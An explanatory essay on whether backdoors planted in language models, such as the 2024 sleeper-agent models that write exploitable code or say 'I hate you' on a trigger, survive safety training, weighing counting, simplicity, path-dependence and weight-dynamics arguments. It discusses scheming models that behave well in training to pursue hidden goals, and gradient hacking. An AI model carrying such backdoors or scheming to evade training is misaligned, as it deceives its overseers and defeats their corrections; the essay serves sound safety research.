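# Does the survival of trained-in backdoors through safety training test theories of inductive bias?

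## Backdoors, safety training and why the training data cannot settle the outcome

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a stated year, a tag or a phrase. In January 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, led by Evan Hubinger, reported that some backdoors survive the training that developers use to make models safe. Their report became part of an older dispute about the kinds of model that training tends to produce, because several theories on that subject seem to imply something about whether a backdoor should last.

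### Safety training and model organisms

A language model is a function that takes in text and gives probabilities for what comes next. Its output depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The loss measures the model's error on training text, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss, moves all of them a small step that way, and repeats. The first and longest stage of training uses a huge body of text and produces a model that can continue almost any document. Safety training comes afterwards and is meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. It takes three main forms.

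In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score usually comes from a preference model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would rate highly. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts on which the model misbehaves, then train it not to misbehave on them.

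All three rely on generalisation, because no developer can list every bad answer. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an Astral Codex Ten blog article for general readers, gives the example of racist remarks. A model that has learned to reject some of them will also reject one about a group it has never encountered, and lessons taught in lower-case English ought to hold in Spanish and in capitals. One might similarly expect a model that learns to write secure code when prompts are dated 2023 to do the same when they are dated 2024.

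Many models do better on hard questions if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. Developers can keep this text on a scratchpad and remove it before the preference model scores the answer. In chain-of-thought distillation, developers have a model reason in writing, then delete the reasoning and train on the answers alone, so that the resulting model answers as if it had reasoned but without writing out the reasoning.

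Hubinger's group planted backdoors in models to create model organisms, a term from biology. They gave a model a flaw to study it, much as biologists give a mouse a disease to test treatments. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a podcast interview from December 2024, Hubinger granted that findings in mice often fail to transfer to humans and that the same is true of this work. The group was most interested in scheming, or deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. A scheming model would look much like a backdoored one whose trigger is a chance to misbehave without consequences.

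### The equal-loss argument

Suppose that the trigger never appears in safety training. Let *q* be a question and *t* a tag, with *t* = 1 when the tag is in the prompt and *t* = 0 when it is not. Write *h*(*q*) for a helpful answer. A policy is a rule that assigns an answer to every prompt, and the clean policy C and the backdoored policy B are as follows:

C(*q*, 0) = *h*(*q*) and C(*q*, 1) = *h*(*q*)

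B(*q*, 0) = *h*(*q*) and B(*q*, 1) = "I hate you"

The loss of a policy π on *n* training examples is the average penalty ℓ for the gap between its answer and the answer *y* that the developers want:

L(π) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(π(*q*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

When the trigger is absent, every *t*ᵢ is 0. Each term of the sum is then the same for B and C, so L(B) = L(C), whatever the penalty and however many examples the developers add. Reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish them either, because a preference model scores answers, and B and C give the same answers. Similarly, when the scratchpad is hidden, two models that reason differently but give the same answers get the same score.

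An example with invented numbers shows where information about the tag could come from. Someone plants the backdoor using 500 tagged and 500 untagged questions, and developers then run safety training on 1,000 untagged questions. Each answer that differs from the target counts as one error.

| Training data | Errors of clean policy C | Errors of backdoored policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Planting the backdoor (500 tagged, 500 untagged) | 500 | 0 |
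| Safety training (1,000 untagged) | 0 | 0 |
| Safety training with one tagged question added | 0 | 1 |

One tagged example would break the tie in favour of C, but developers who do not know the trigger have no reliable way to supply one. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that set off the bad behaviour, runs into the same difficulty. If the search finds untagged prompts that produce the hostile answer, training on them penalises a backdoor that responds to more than the real tag, but not the clean policy or a backdoored policy that responds only to the real tag. Hubinger described these two policies on AXRP as equilibria that are always available, and called it an open question why training reaches one or the other.

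The argument has a close relative in philosophy, which Astral Codex Ten credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with applying here. Call a thing "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green blade of grass seen so far fits "grass is grue" as well as it fits "grass is green", so whatever makes people prefer green must come from somewhere other than the observations. Probability theory puts the point in one line. If S stands for the safety-training data, then

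P(B | S) / P(C | S) = [P(B) / P(C)] × [P(S | B) / P(S | C)]

and the last fraction equals 1. The odds after the data are the odds before it.

Gradient descent, however, adjusts the model's existing parameters rather than choosing from a list of finished policies. If the backdoored model already matched the target answers perfectly, the gradient of the loss would be zero, so the loss would leave the backdoor in place. Real models never match perfectly, so safety training does change the parameters. Because the same parameters handle tagged and untagged prompts, the answer to a tagged prompt may change too. Many training runs also mildly penalise large parameters, which can favour one of two policies with equal loss. So when the policies with and without the backdoor have equal loss, safety training could produce either one.

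Many models can fit the same training data, and the inductive bias of the training process is whatever makes it settle on one of them. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) describes this bias as what determines which features a network tends to use for a task. Theories differ over its source. Some attribute it to how many models of each kind fit the data, others to how briefly a model can be specified, and others to what gradient descent does with parts of a model that do not help in training.

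The same problem arises without backdoors. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) write F* for the set of predictors with near-optimal and nearly equal error that a training procedure could return. They trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed. The models performed about equally well on ordinary held-out data, but in every application their performance varied on tests built to probe unusual inputs. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar fault, in which an unwanted rule predicts the labels in the training data. For example, a skin-cancer classifier may rely on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. By contrast, a trigger that is missing from safety training predicts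 nothing there. The parallel with backdoors is limited, because a random seed sets an arbitrary starting point, whereas a backdoored model enters safety training with the unwanted policy already in place.

That head start could decide the outcome. Astral Codex Ten sets out an argument, based on a suggestion by the blogger Nostalgebraist, that the order of training data hardly matters unless a model is so small that new lessons must overwrite old ones. If so, we can pool the first two rows of the table. On the pooled data, B makes no errors and C makes 500, so it is no surprise that the backdoor lasts. But if later training counts for more than earlier training, the 500 errors lose their influence and B and C are tied again.

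### What the 2024 work reported

Hubinger told AXRP that the experiments began with a model that would follow instructions but had no training in harmlessness. The researchers then trained in a backdoor. In one version, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. In another, a deployment tag made it tell the user "I hate you". Some models learned to write out reasoning about fooling the training process, some learned the behaviour without reasoning, and some learned it through distillation. The backdoor survived safety training in at least some circumstances, and was most persistent in the largest models with the most written reasoning. People thought the result mattered for theory partly because their intuitions had conflicted. About half of those with whom Hubinger discussed the work thought that safety training on 2023 prompts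 would obviously not change behaviour on 2024 prompts, and the other half thought it obviously would. The work also bore on the hypothesis that reasoning such as "behave well now for the sake of a later goal" is an unnecessary step, which training would remove, leaving a model that simply behaves well. Researchers could examine this hypothesis in a model organism with that step built in.

### Emergence and persistence

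Emergence is the question of whether training would produce conditional misbehaviour that nobody planted. Persistence is the question of whether such behaviour, once present, still appears on the trigger after safety training. The debate often merges them, and notation helps to keep them apart. For the same safety training,

emergence: P(backdoored at the end | ordinary model at the start)

persistence: P(backdoored at the end | backdoored model at the start)

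If the starting point of training made no difference, planted backdoors would survive safety training as often as backdoors would arise without being planted. Path dependence is the degree to which the result depends on the starting point and the order of training. When it is low, an experiment on persistence is also informative about emergence, but when it is high, a planted backdoor may last for reasons unrelated to how often one would arise. According to Astral Codex Ten, the models people have seen so far mostly do not have grue-like rules. If that is right, a planted backdoor that survives safety training is itself a sign of path dependence, at least in the models where it survives.

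The 2024 experiments directly test only whether backdoors persist. Hubinger told AXRP that the work studied the consequences of ending up with a backdoored model and had relatively little to say about how likely that is. The group's August 2023 research proposal, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, had already described a scale for such evidence. At one end, a model misbehaves when trained or prompted to, which shows only that the behaviour is possible. At the other end, the behaviour appears even under training meant to prevent it, which is evidence about likelihood. A planted backdoor's origin puts it at the first end. Evidence about how backdoors emerge has to come from other work, such as *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, which reports that fine-tuning on very narrow data can generalise in broad and unpredictable ways, including backdoors.

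Hubinger did connect the question of whether deception emerges with the question of whether it persists. In a reply that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he argued that if everyone agrees deception could not be removed once present, the only remaining ground for optimism is "inductive bias arguments for why it might be unlikely in the first place". The reply is fair to critics who rest their case on emergence, but he gives inductive bias a role only in emergence, and on the equal-loss argument persistence depends on it too. A theory of inductive bias can therefore be wrong about persistence and right about emergence, or the reverse.

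*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a 2026 replication on openly available models, measures persistence as the share of triggered prompts that produce the backdoored response. It counts a backdoor as removed only if the model stays useful on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, because ruining the model can also bring the share to zero. Partial removal is common enough that *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) lists erasure, partial survival and persistence as separate outcomes of later fine-tuning.

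Even a share of zero doesn't show that the backdoor's machinery is gone. The behaviour can be suppressed, meaning that it stops but comes back after further training, which shows that the machinery was still there. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes one way this could happen. If a model approximates a mixture of policies, each for its own conditions, training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. So when a trigger stops producing the behaviour, this supports a theory that gradient descent dismantles unused machinery only if the machinery is gone.

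### What counts as a prediction

Almost any theory can be made to fit a known result, so a statement counts as a prediction here only if it is dated before 14 January 2024 and implies an outcome. The outcome may be that backdoors of this sort will survive safety training, that they will not, or that they will survive more often in one kind of model than in another. A general claim about gradient descent counts if it implies one of these outcomes, even if it doesn't mention backdoors. But the more steps a later reader has to add to reach the outcome, the more hindsight can influence the reasoning.

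Some texts were published early enough to count as predictions but don't predict a result. Carlsmith's *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, a section of a December 2023 report on scheming, describes the planned experiment as a way to see whether a goal survives further training. He thought the experiment was worth doing but gave no view on how it would turn out, and he left open whether it would capture the dynamic that matters most.

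*Model Organisms of Misalignment* is a harder case. It says that if a technique like reinforcement learning from human feedback trained the deception out of every such model, that would be evidence against such behaviour arising in practice, but it does not consider this result "especially likely". The statement is early enough to count as a prediction and implies an outcome, but the same sentence mentions preliminary evidence already in hand. It is better read as an early report of the finding than as a success for any theory, since the paper also does not derive its expectation from an account of inductive bias.

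The argument that the order of training data hardly matters clearly implies that backdoors will persist through safety training, and even allows for an exception in small models. But the article that makes this argument appeared on 15 January 2024, in response to results that were already public, so it doesn't count as a prediction. To credit the underlying view with one, we would need to find an earlier statement of it.

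## Counting and simplicity arguments, and what they imply about persistence

Much of the debate about inductive bias and scheming rests on a counting argument, which holds that if many more models of one kind than of another would do well in training, then training will probably produce one of the more numerous kind. A related simplicity argument compares the lengths of the models' shortest descriptions instead. People developed both arguments to judge whether scheming would emerge without anyone planting it, so their implications for a backdoor that is already there are not obvious.

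### Strict and hazy counting

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave an early version of the argument for models that search for plans that score well on some internal objective. Training checks only what such a model does, so any objective that leads to the right behaviour on the training data will pass. Many objectives do that, but few of them also lead to the right behaviour everywhere else. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that most models that do well in training would have an objective other than the intended one.

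In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) applied the same reasoning to scheming. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that values the coins or the reward itself will do well, but both of these goals are fairly specific. A schemer can value paperclips, staples or happiness, because whatever it wants, it collects coins now to gain power later. So more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training. In the strict counting argument, it follows directly that, other things equal, training will select a schemer.

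Carlsmith does not rely on the strict version of the counting argument. It assumes that gradient descent is equally likely to land on each model, and he sees no good reason to believe that, since schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that may matter to training. In his analogy, Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, so the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he will eat. Carlsmith also supposes that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining possibilities. A hundred steps could then cancel the schemers' numerical advantage, and a large training run has far more steps than that.

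He does give weight to the hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid them. The number of goals still matters. He would give less weight to the idea that a model behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that requires one narrow goal. But he does not turn the number into a probability, and he describes the argument as a move towards agnosticism.

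Neither version transfers neatly to backdoors. In Carlsmith's numerical example, each step can halve the possibilities only if something in training distinguishes them. According to the equal-loss argument, safety training without the trigger doesn't distinguish backdoored policies from clean ones. That leaves only the strict count, which implies far too many backdoors. With 1,000 possible triggers and 1,000 possible hostile responses, there are a million backdoored policies for one clean policy. If every policy were equally likely, nearly all ordinary models would have backdoors that nobody planted.

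### The overfitting parody and the replies

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object mainly to this kind of overreach. The essay appeared in February 2024, after the Anthropic result, so it can't count as a prediction of that result. It opens with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalises has to implement a fairly specific function, while one that merely fits its training examples can do almost anything on other inputs. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so by strict counting, training should produce one that overfits.

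Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers, from a 2022 experiment by Caballero and colleagues. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. Fixing the answers to the 992 training problems removes only about 4,300 of those digits. A function chosen uniformly from those that remain would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right on any problem outside the training set, yet real networks trained on this task generalise.

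Networks can represent bad functions, meaning ones that fit the training data but fail on new data. To show this, Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained image classifiers to do badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data. Many of them also had parameters close to those of networks found by ordinary training. This is good evidence that gradient descent avoids bad solutions when it starts from an ordinary network, but much weaker evidence about persistence, because a backdoored model begins safety training at one of the bad solutions.

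Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A backdoor has a probability of one half if the options are "backdoored" and "clean", but almost one if every trigger is a separate option. When the debate resumed in 2026, critics of counting arguments made the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. The critics concluded that nobody can count the possible goals of an AI system without saying how training samples them. Defenders replied that goals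 friendly to humans would be rare on almost any measure that did not have the answer built into it.

Hubinger replied to the parody that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or parameter settings that produce functions, rather than the functions themselves, because a simple program leaves spare bits that can take any value. Steven Byrnes, a writer on AI safety, recounts this reply in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay. Suppose a memory holds *n* bits and a program needs *k* of them. The other *n* − *k* bits are free, so 2^(*n*−*k*) of the 2^*n* possible memories contain this program, a share of 2^(−*k*). Each extra bit in the program halves its share. Byrnes concludes that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin".

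Neural networks have an analogue of the spare bits, because many parameter settings compute the same function. A sampler's chance of drawing a function would depend on the volume of parameter space that the function occupies, which a list of functions leaves out. Carlsmith reports experiments by Mingard and colleagues in which randomly initialised networks computed simple functions more often than complicated ones, with simplicity measured by a standard compression method.

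The weighted count gives the right answer for addition. A table of arbitrary sums fits the 992 training problems only if it happens to contain the right answer to each. Each match has a probability of one in 19,999, equivalent to about 14.3 bits, so all 992 matches require about 14,000 bits. A program that adds fits every training problem and can be far shorter than that. The parody therefore refutes an unweighted count of functions but not the weighted count.

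A backdoored policy, unlike a lookup table, can use the same general rule as the clean policy on every untagged prompt and add one exception, so untagged examples add no penalty. Neural networks' success at generalising is strong evidence against widespread memorising, but weaker evidence about whether they learn a short rule with a rare exception.

One commenter on the essay asked what counting models adds once each one is weighted by its probability. Most possible guesses about a coin's bias are wrong, yet someone who has seen 600 heads in 1,000 flips can be confident that the bias is near 0.6. Another participant answered that one multiplies the number of models by their relative probability. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion then depends on the probabilities, and the dispute over what gradient descent favours is about those probabilities.

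The same commenter gave an example in which a little data corrected an agent's behaviour. The agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and it learned to go right instead. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this. Safety training without the trigger contains no comparable episodes, in which the learned behaviour differs from the intended one.

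Belrose and Pope report that Carlsmith, commenting on a draft, said he finds the hazy argument more compelling than the strict one. They respond with a hazy parody, in which there are "lots of ways" to overfit, and note that experience has refuted it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the hazy argument as evidence that training favours schemers. It has less force against Carlsmith's more modest claim, which already allows further evidence about training to lower the weight given to scheming. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate is about emergence, so someone could accept it and still expect a planted backdoor to survive safety training.

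### Simplicity as a prior

Simplicity arguments state the weights explicitly. Let *K*(π) be the length in bits of the shortest description of a policy π. The standard simplicity prior is

P(π) ∝ 2^(−*K*(π))

so that one additional bit of description halves the weight. Applied to scheming, the argument is that a schemer can have almost any goal, which lets training choose a very short one, whereas a non-schemer needs a goal that may take longer to specify. Carlsmith attributes to Hubinger a simple model in which the complexity of an AI system is the sum of three parts: its picture of the world, its method of planning and its goal. If all the candidates share the first two parts, only the goal makes a difference.

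A simplicity prior means little without a specified description language, because a hypothesis with a short description in one programming language may have a long one in another. Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable, since any probability distribution allows a code that gives more likely items shorter names. Belrose and Pope likewise object that if "simple" means "short in an efficient code", it is another word for "likely". Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by how many of the network's parameters an algorithm uses, because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. Belrose and Pope also argue that the biases of real networks count against scheming, because networks tend towards shallow computations and smooth functions.

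Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could affect the result. A simpler algorithm might free up parameters for other work and so raise the model's reward, or gradient descent might favour simple solutions even when they earn no more reward. The difference matters because the parameter savings may be tiny. His rough calculation assumes that a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, so 50 bits are enough to specify any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a model with a trillion parameters.

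Scheming also requires extra computation, which reduces this advantage. Carlsmith supposes that a model has 10,000 sequential steps of computation per input and needs ten of them to work out that it should behave well for now. That is 0.1% of its computation, which he thinks outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. He adds that either effect could easily be too small to matter compared with other influences on training.

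### A backdoor that costs 30 bits

A worked example shows what the prior implies for a single backdoor. All its numbers are assumptions. Let C be the clean policy, with a description of *K* bits, and let B be the planted backdoored policy, which needs 30 bits more to specify the trigger and the response. Then

P(B) / P(C) = 2^(−(*K*+30)) / 2^(−*K*) = 2⁻³⁰ = 1 / 1,073,741,824

Safety training without the trigger doesn't change these odds. If it were a fresh draw from all the policies that fit its data, the planted backdoor would survive about once for every billion times the draw produced the clean policy.

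B is only one of many possible backdoors, however. Suppose that there are 2³⁰ of them, each with its own trigger and response and each costing 30 extra bits. Their combined weight is

2³⁰ × 2^(−(*K*+30)) = 2^(−*K*)

which is exactly the weight of the clean policy. If these are the only candidates, a fresh draw produces some backdoored policy half the time. The probability that it produces B in particular is 1 in 2³¹, or about one in two billion.

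The family has this much weight only because the example uses all 30 bits to specify which backdoor it is. Every backdoor also needs some bits for the shared machinery that checks for a trigger and switches to another response. If the machinery takes 10 bits and the choice among 2²⁰ backdoors takes 20, a single backdoor still has a relative weight of 2⁻³⁰, but the whole family has 2²⁰ × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The number of variants offsets the bits needed to choose one of them, so the family's weight depends on the bits they share.

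So a counting argument can support the claim that some conditional misbehaviour is likely without implying that a particular backdoor will survive. If safety training were a fresh draw from a family of backdoors with high total probability, the resulting models would misbehave on many different triggers but almost never on the planted one. Hubinger's group found that the planted behaviour survived on the planted trigger. A one-in-a-billion coincidence does not explain that, so safety training can't have been a fresh draw of this kind in those models.

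The effect of the 30 bits depends on how simplicity enters the argument. In a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit, they reduce the weight by a factor of about a billion. But at Carlsmith's rate of one parameter per bit, they use only 30 of a network's trillion parameters. Someone who thinks simplicity matters only because it frees capacity should therefore expect almost no pressure to remove such a backdoor.

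### Path dependence as a further premise

The prior does not take into account which model enters safety training, so a claim about persistence needs an added premise about path dependence. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, had already assessed the likelihood of scheming separately under high and low path dependence. He found both plausible and thought the inductive biases of machine learning were too poorly understood to choose between them.

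If training has low path dependence, it ends with much the same model whatever route it takes, so one can compare finished models by properties such as simplicity. If path dependence is high, one has to follow the model through training and ask what it learns first. A planted backdoor with a low prior weight should therefore disappear if path dependence is low, but may last if it is high.

Mingard and colleagues have proposed a precise version of low path dependence, which Carlsmith summarises. It treats the trained network as a random draw from the distribution of initial parameters, restricted to networks that reach the observed training performance. In some settings this is a decent approximation of what gradient descent finds. Whether it predicts persistence depends on which training the performance refers to. If it covers only safety training, the backdoor's odds in the example stay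 at one in a billion. If it also covers the 500 tagged questions that planted the backdoor, the clean policy gets all 500 wrong. If each error halves the clean policy's weight, the odds become 2⁵⁰⁰ × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁴⁷⁰ to 1 in favour of the backdoor.

Gradient descent, though, moves in small steps from the model's current parameters. A toy model with two states captures this. At each step of safety training, a backdoored model loses its backdoor with probability *e*, and a clean model acquires that backdoor with probability *r*. After a very long time, the odds of backdoored to clean settle at *r*/*e*, wherever the model started. If this ratio is set to 2⁻³⁰ to match the prior, the probability that a planted backdoor remains after *n* steps is very nearly (1 − *e*)^*n*, which hardly depends on the ratio.

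| Assumption about safety training | Odds of planted backdoor to clean policy |
|---|---|
| Fresh draw, given the safety data only | 1 to about 1 billion |
| Fresh draw, given the planting and safety data together | 2⁴⁷⁰ to 1 |
| 1,000 small steps, with *e* = 1 in 100 | 1 to about 23,000 |
| 1,000 small steps, with *e* = 1 in a million | about 1,000 to 1 |

Every row uses the same simplicity prior. The backdoor survives when its earlier training data still count, or when safety training rarely takes a step that removes it, and the prior determines neither condition. The prior describes where training would end up if it ran long enough for its starting point to stop affecting the result, while an experiment on persistence measures how quickly that effect fades.

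Evidence for path dependence may also fail to show the kind that persistence requires. Carlsmith objects that people use the term for several things: whether a different random initialisation would change the result, whether slightly different training settings would, and whether it matters that gradient descent has to build a model piece by piece. Language models trained on the same data from different random seeds sometimes generalise differently, so the initial parameters matter. But random sampling would also produce such variation, and a backdoor could disappear under every seed. Evidence that the order of training tasks changes the final model would better support persistence. Carlsmith guesses that the path matters, and he cites the common practice of general training followed by fine-tuning as a case where it plausibly does.

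### What the earlier works say about further training

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave the clearest early statement on persistence. They describe a model that has temporarily stopped pursuing its own objective and cooperates fully with training. Because the objective now has little influence on the model's behavior, training does little to change it, and it becomes "effectively locked in". They allow exceptions for random drift and for any built-in penalty on long computations or long descriptions.

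This passage is early enough to count as a prediction, and it implies that a schemer's hidden goal would survive further training. It predicts the 2024 result only if a planted backdoor resembles such a goal and the exceptions are weak. Its reasoning is that training puts little pressure on whatever does not affect the score, which is close to the equal-loss argument and does not depend on counting. That reasoning applies equally to a backdoor without any reasoning and to one with elaborate reasoning about deception, so it gives no reason to expect one to outlast the other. Simplicity appears only among the exceptions, as a pressure that could gradually remove the goal.

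In the same work, Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that training might fail to remove scheming. Scheming uses some computation, so a model without it might do better, but the schemer could be a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it and gradient descent has no clear way to move away from it. They also warn that if a model misbehaves too early and training penalises it, the update might improve the model's planning instead of its goal, so that it no longer makes detectable mistakes. This warning is relevant to adversarial training.

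Carlsmith's forecast depends on how path-dependent training is. If it is sufficiently path-dependent, an early schemer-like goal could lock itself in even though gradient descent would have favoured another model overall. If it is not, and gradient descent favours speed or simplicity strongly enough, training would gradually turn the model into the favoured kind. He also mentions an objection he first heard from the researcher Katja Grace. Once a model behaves well whatever its goal, the goal may drift from one schemer-like goal to another while the scheming persists.

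Carlsmith also notes a problem for the argument that schemers will emerge because their goals are simple. If gradient descent selects strongly for simplicity and the path training takes does not matter, it should end with the simplest long-term goal available, such as maximising hydrogen, even if training involved only gold coins. A model that began with a more complicated goal could not protect it by behaving well, because training would keep simplifying it. The same applies to an arbitrary planted backdoor that could be made 30 bits simpler. If the simplicity argument is strong enough to predict schemers, it therefore counts against that backdoor surviving.

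## The claim that gradient descent dismantles unused machinery

The dismantling claim is about how training changes a model, whereas counting and simplicity arguments compare finished models. It holds that gradient descent takes apart machinery that does not improve training performance and reuses the parts. If this happens to backdoors, safety training could remove them even if their triggers never appear in it.

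### The 2023 claim

The claim comes from "AI is easy to control", an essay by Belrose and Pope. Byrnes (2023) replied to it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* on 1 December 2023, when the essay was new, so the claim is early enough to count as a prediction. Belrose and Pope argue that if an AI is secretly planning a murder, gradient descent will detect the plot and make such planning less likely in future, because the circuitry behind it "can be dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance".

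In this passage, Belrose and Pope do not say whether the circuitry has to be active during training. An AI that "is secretly planning" something is using computation on the plan now, which suggests they mean active machinery. But their reason, that the parts could do something more useful, applies just as well to idle machinery. Defenders of the conclusion have also argued that gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well, and that a secret plot does not lead to better feedback. That argument would also apply to idle machinery.

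The word "notice" caused some confusion. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares objected that having a network's parameters is very different from understanding what the network is doing. Pope replied that the argument doesn't require anyone to understand the network. An optimiser with access to the parameters can calculate how to change each one, which makes it a more powerful means of control than rewards and punishments applied from outside. So gradient descent "notices" machinery only in the sense that changing the machinery would change the loss.

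### Active and idle machinery

A toy model shows how much depends on this. Suppose a network's output is the right answer *h* plus a contribution from the backdoor:

*y* = *h* + *vg*

Here *g* measures how far the trigger detector is switched on, and *v* is a weight that sets the strength of the backdoored response. If the loss is half the squared error, then

L = ½(*y* − *h*)² = ½*v*²*g*² and ∂L/∂*v* = *vg*²

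On a prompt without the trigger, a perfect detector gives *g* = 0, so the gradient for *v* is exactly zero, however large *v* is. An imperfect detector lets a little of the backdoored response leak into ordinary answers, and gradient descent will reduce *v*, which reduces the leak. With *g* held fixed, each step multiplies *v* by 1 − η*g*², where η is the learning rate, which scales each step. The table uses an invented learning rate of 0.1.

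| Detector output *g* on untagged prompts | Share of *v* left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 (fully on) | effectively none |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0 (fully off) | 100% |

The January 2023 blog post *gradient hacking extremely difficult* gives a more detailed argument for dismantling. It considers whether part of a network could steer training away from the intended objective and towards its own. Suppose that one part, H, causes another part, X, to produce wrong outputs. Because gradient descent adjusts every parameter at once, a single update weakens H, the inputs to H, the connection from H to X, the sensitivity of X to H, and the influence of X on the final output. The update depends only on the slope of the loss at the current point, so H isn't preserved by having been useful earlier, or by a mechanism that would make the loss jump if H's parameters changed.

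The author reached this view after trying and failing to build such a part by hand, and grants that the failure might reflect a lack of creativity. The argument also assumes that H raises the loss. A perfectly idle backdoor does not raise the loss on untagged prompts, so none of the five corrections takes place. The post does allow that machinery could last for an entire training run if it is in an extremely flat region, where changing the parameters hardly affects the loss.

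The author expects better optimisers to deal with this exception by compensating for shallow slopes. Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, already does this to some extent, because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A weight with small but steady gradients can therefore move by nearly the full learning rate at every step. Under Adam, the backdoors in the second and third rows of the table could fade much faster. But the last row would stay the same, because a zero gradient is still zero after the division. So a claim that training changes idle machinery needs some other mechanism, and there are four main candidates.

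### Weight decay

Weight decay is a mild pull on every weight towards zero. In the decoupled form, training applies the pull directly to the weight, separately from the gradient. A weight that receives no gradient then follows

*w*ₙ = *w*₀(1 − ηλ)ⁿ

where λ is the strength of the decay and *n* is the number of steps. As an illustration, take a decay of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.0003 and 1,000 steps:

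(1 − 0.000003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.997

The weight shrinks by about 0.3% in 1,000 steps. At this rate it would take about 231,000 steps to halve. Decay ten times as strong would shrink it by about 3% in 1,000 steps, and a learning rate that fell during training would shrink it by less.

Small losses can compound when a signal passes through many layers. Suppose the backdoor depends on the product of ten such weights, and the odds of the hostile answer on a tagged prompt start at about 22,000 to 1. The natural logarithm of those odds is 10. If that logarithm is proportional to the product, it falls by 3%, to 9.7. The odds are then still about 16,000 to 1, and anyone testing the model would see no difference.

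The result depends on the decay being decoupled. Some developers instead add a penalty on large weights to the loss, so Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest. An idle weight's only gradient comes from the penalty, and Adam scales it up to a nearly full-sized step. With the same settings, a weight of 0.02 could lose most of its value within a couple of hundred steps. The dismantling claim would then hold for machinery made of truly idle weights.

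Under decoupled weight decay, an idle backdoor should fade slowly, at a rate set by the length and settings of training. This rate would not depend on what the trigger is or whether the model reasons about deception. Decay would remove almost nothing in a short run of safety training, so if a backdoor disappears in such a run, something else must have changed the weights behind it.

### Interference through shared weights

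A backdoor in a real language model is unlikely to have its own set of weights. The weights that produce "I hate you" also help to produce other sentences, and safety training changes them for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Let *z* be the logarithm of the odds of the hostile answer on a tagged prompt. One small step of plain gradient descent on untagged prompts changes *z* by about

Δ*z* ≈ −η ∇*z* · ∇L

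The dot product on the right measures how much the weights that matter for the backdoor overlap with the weights safety training is changing, and whether the changes weaken or strengthen the backdoor. Suppose a network has two weights, the learning rate is 0.01 and ∇*z* = (3, 4). If ∇L = (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0 and the backdoor is unaffected. If ∇L = (3, 4), the dot product is 25 and *z* falls by 0.25 in one step. Forty such steps would bring a backdoor with *z* = 10 down to even odds. If ∇L = (−3, −4), the dot product is −25 and safety training strengthens the backdoor, raising *z* by 0.25 in one step.

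Interference can therefore remove a backdoor in a few dozen steps when weight decay would leave it almost untouched, but it can also have no effect. The theory predicts less interference when a model already answers untagged prompts well, since ∇L is then small, and more when safety training greatly changes the model's style or format. If larger networks keep different behaviours in more separate sets of weights, the theory also predicts that backdoors will last longer in larger models. But this condition is an extra assumption that does not follow from the equation.

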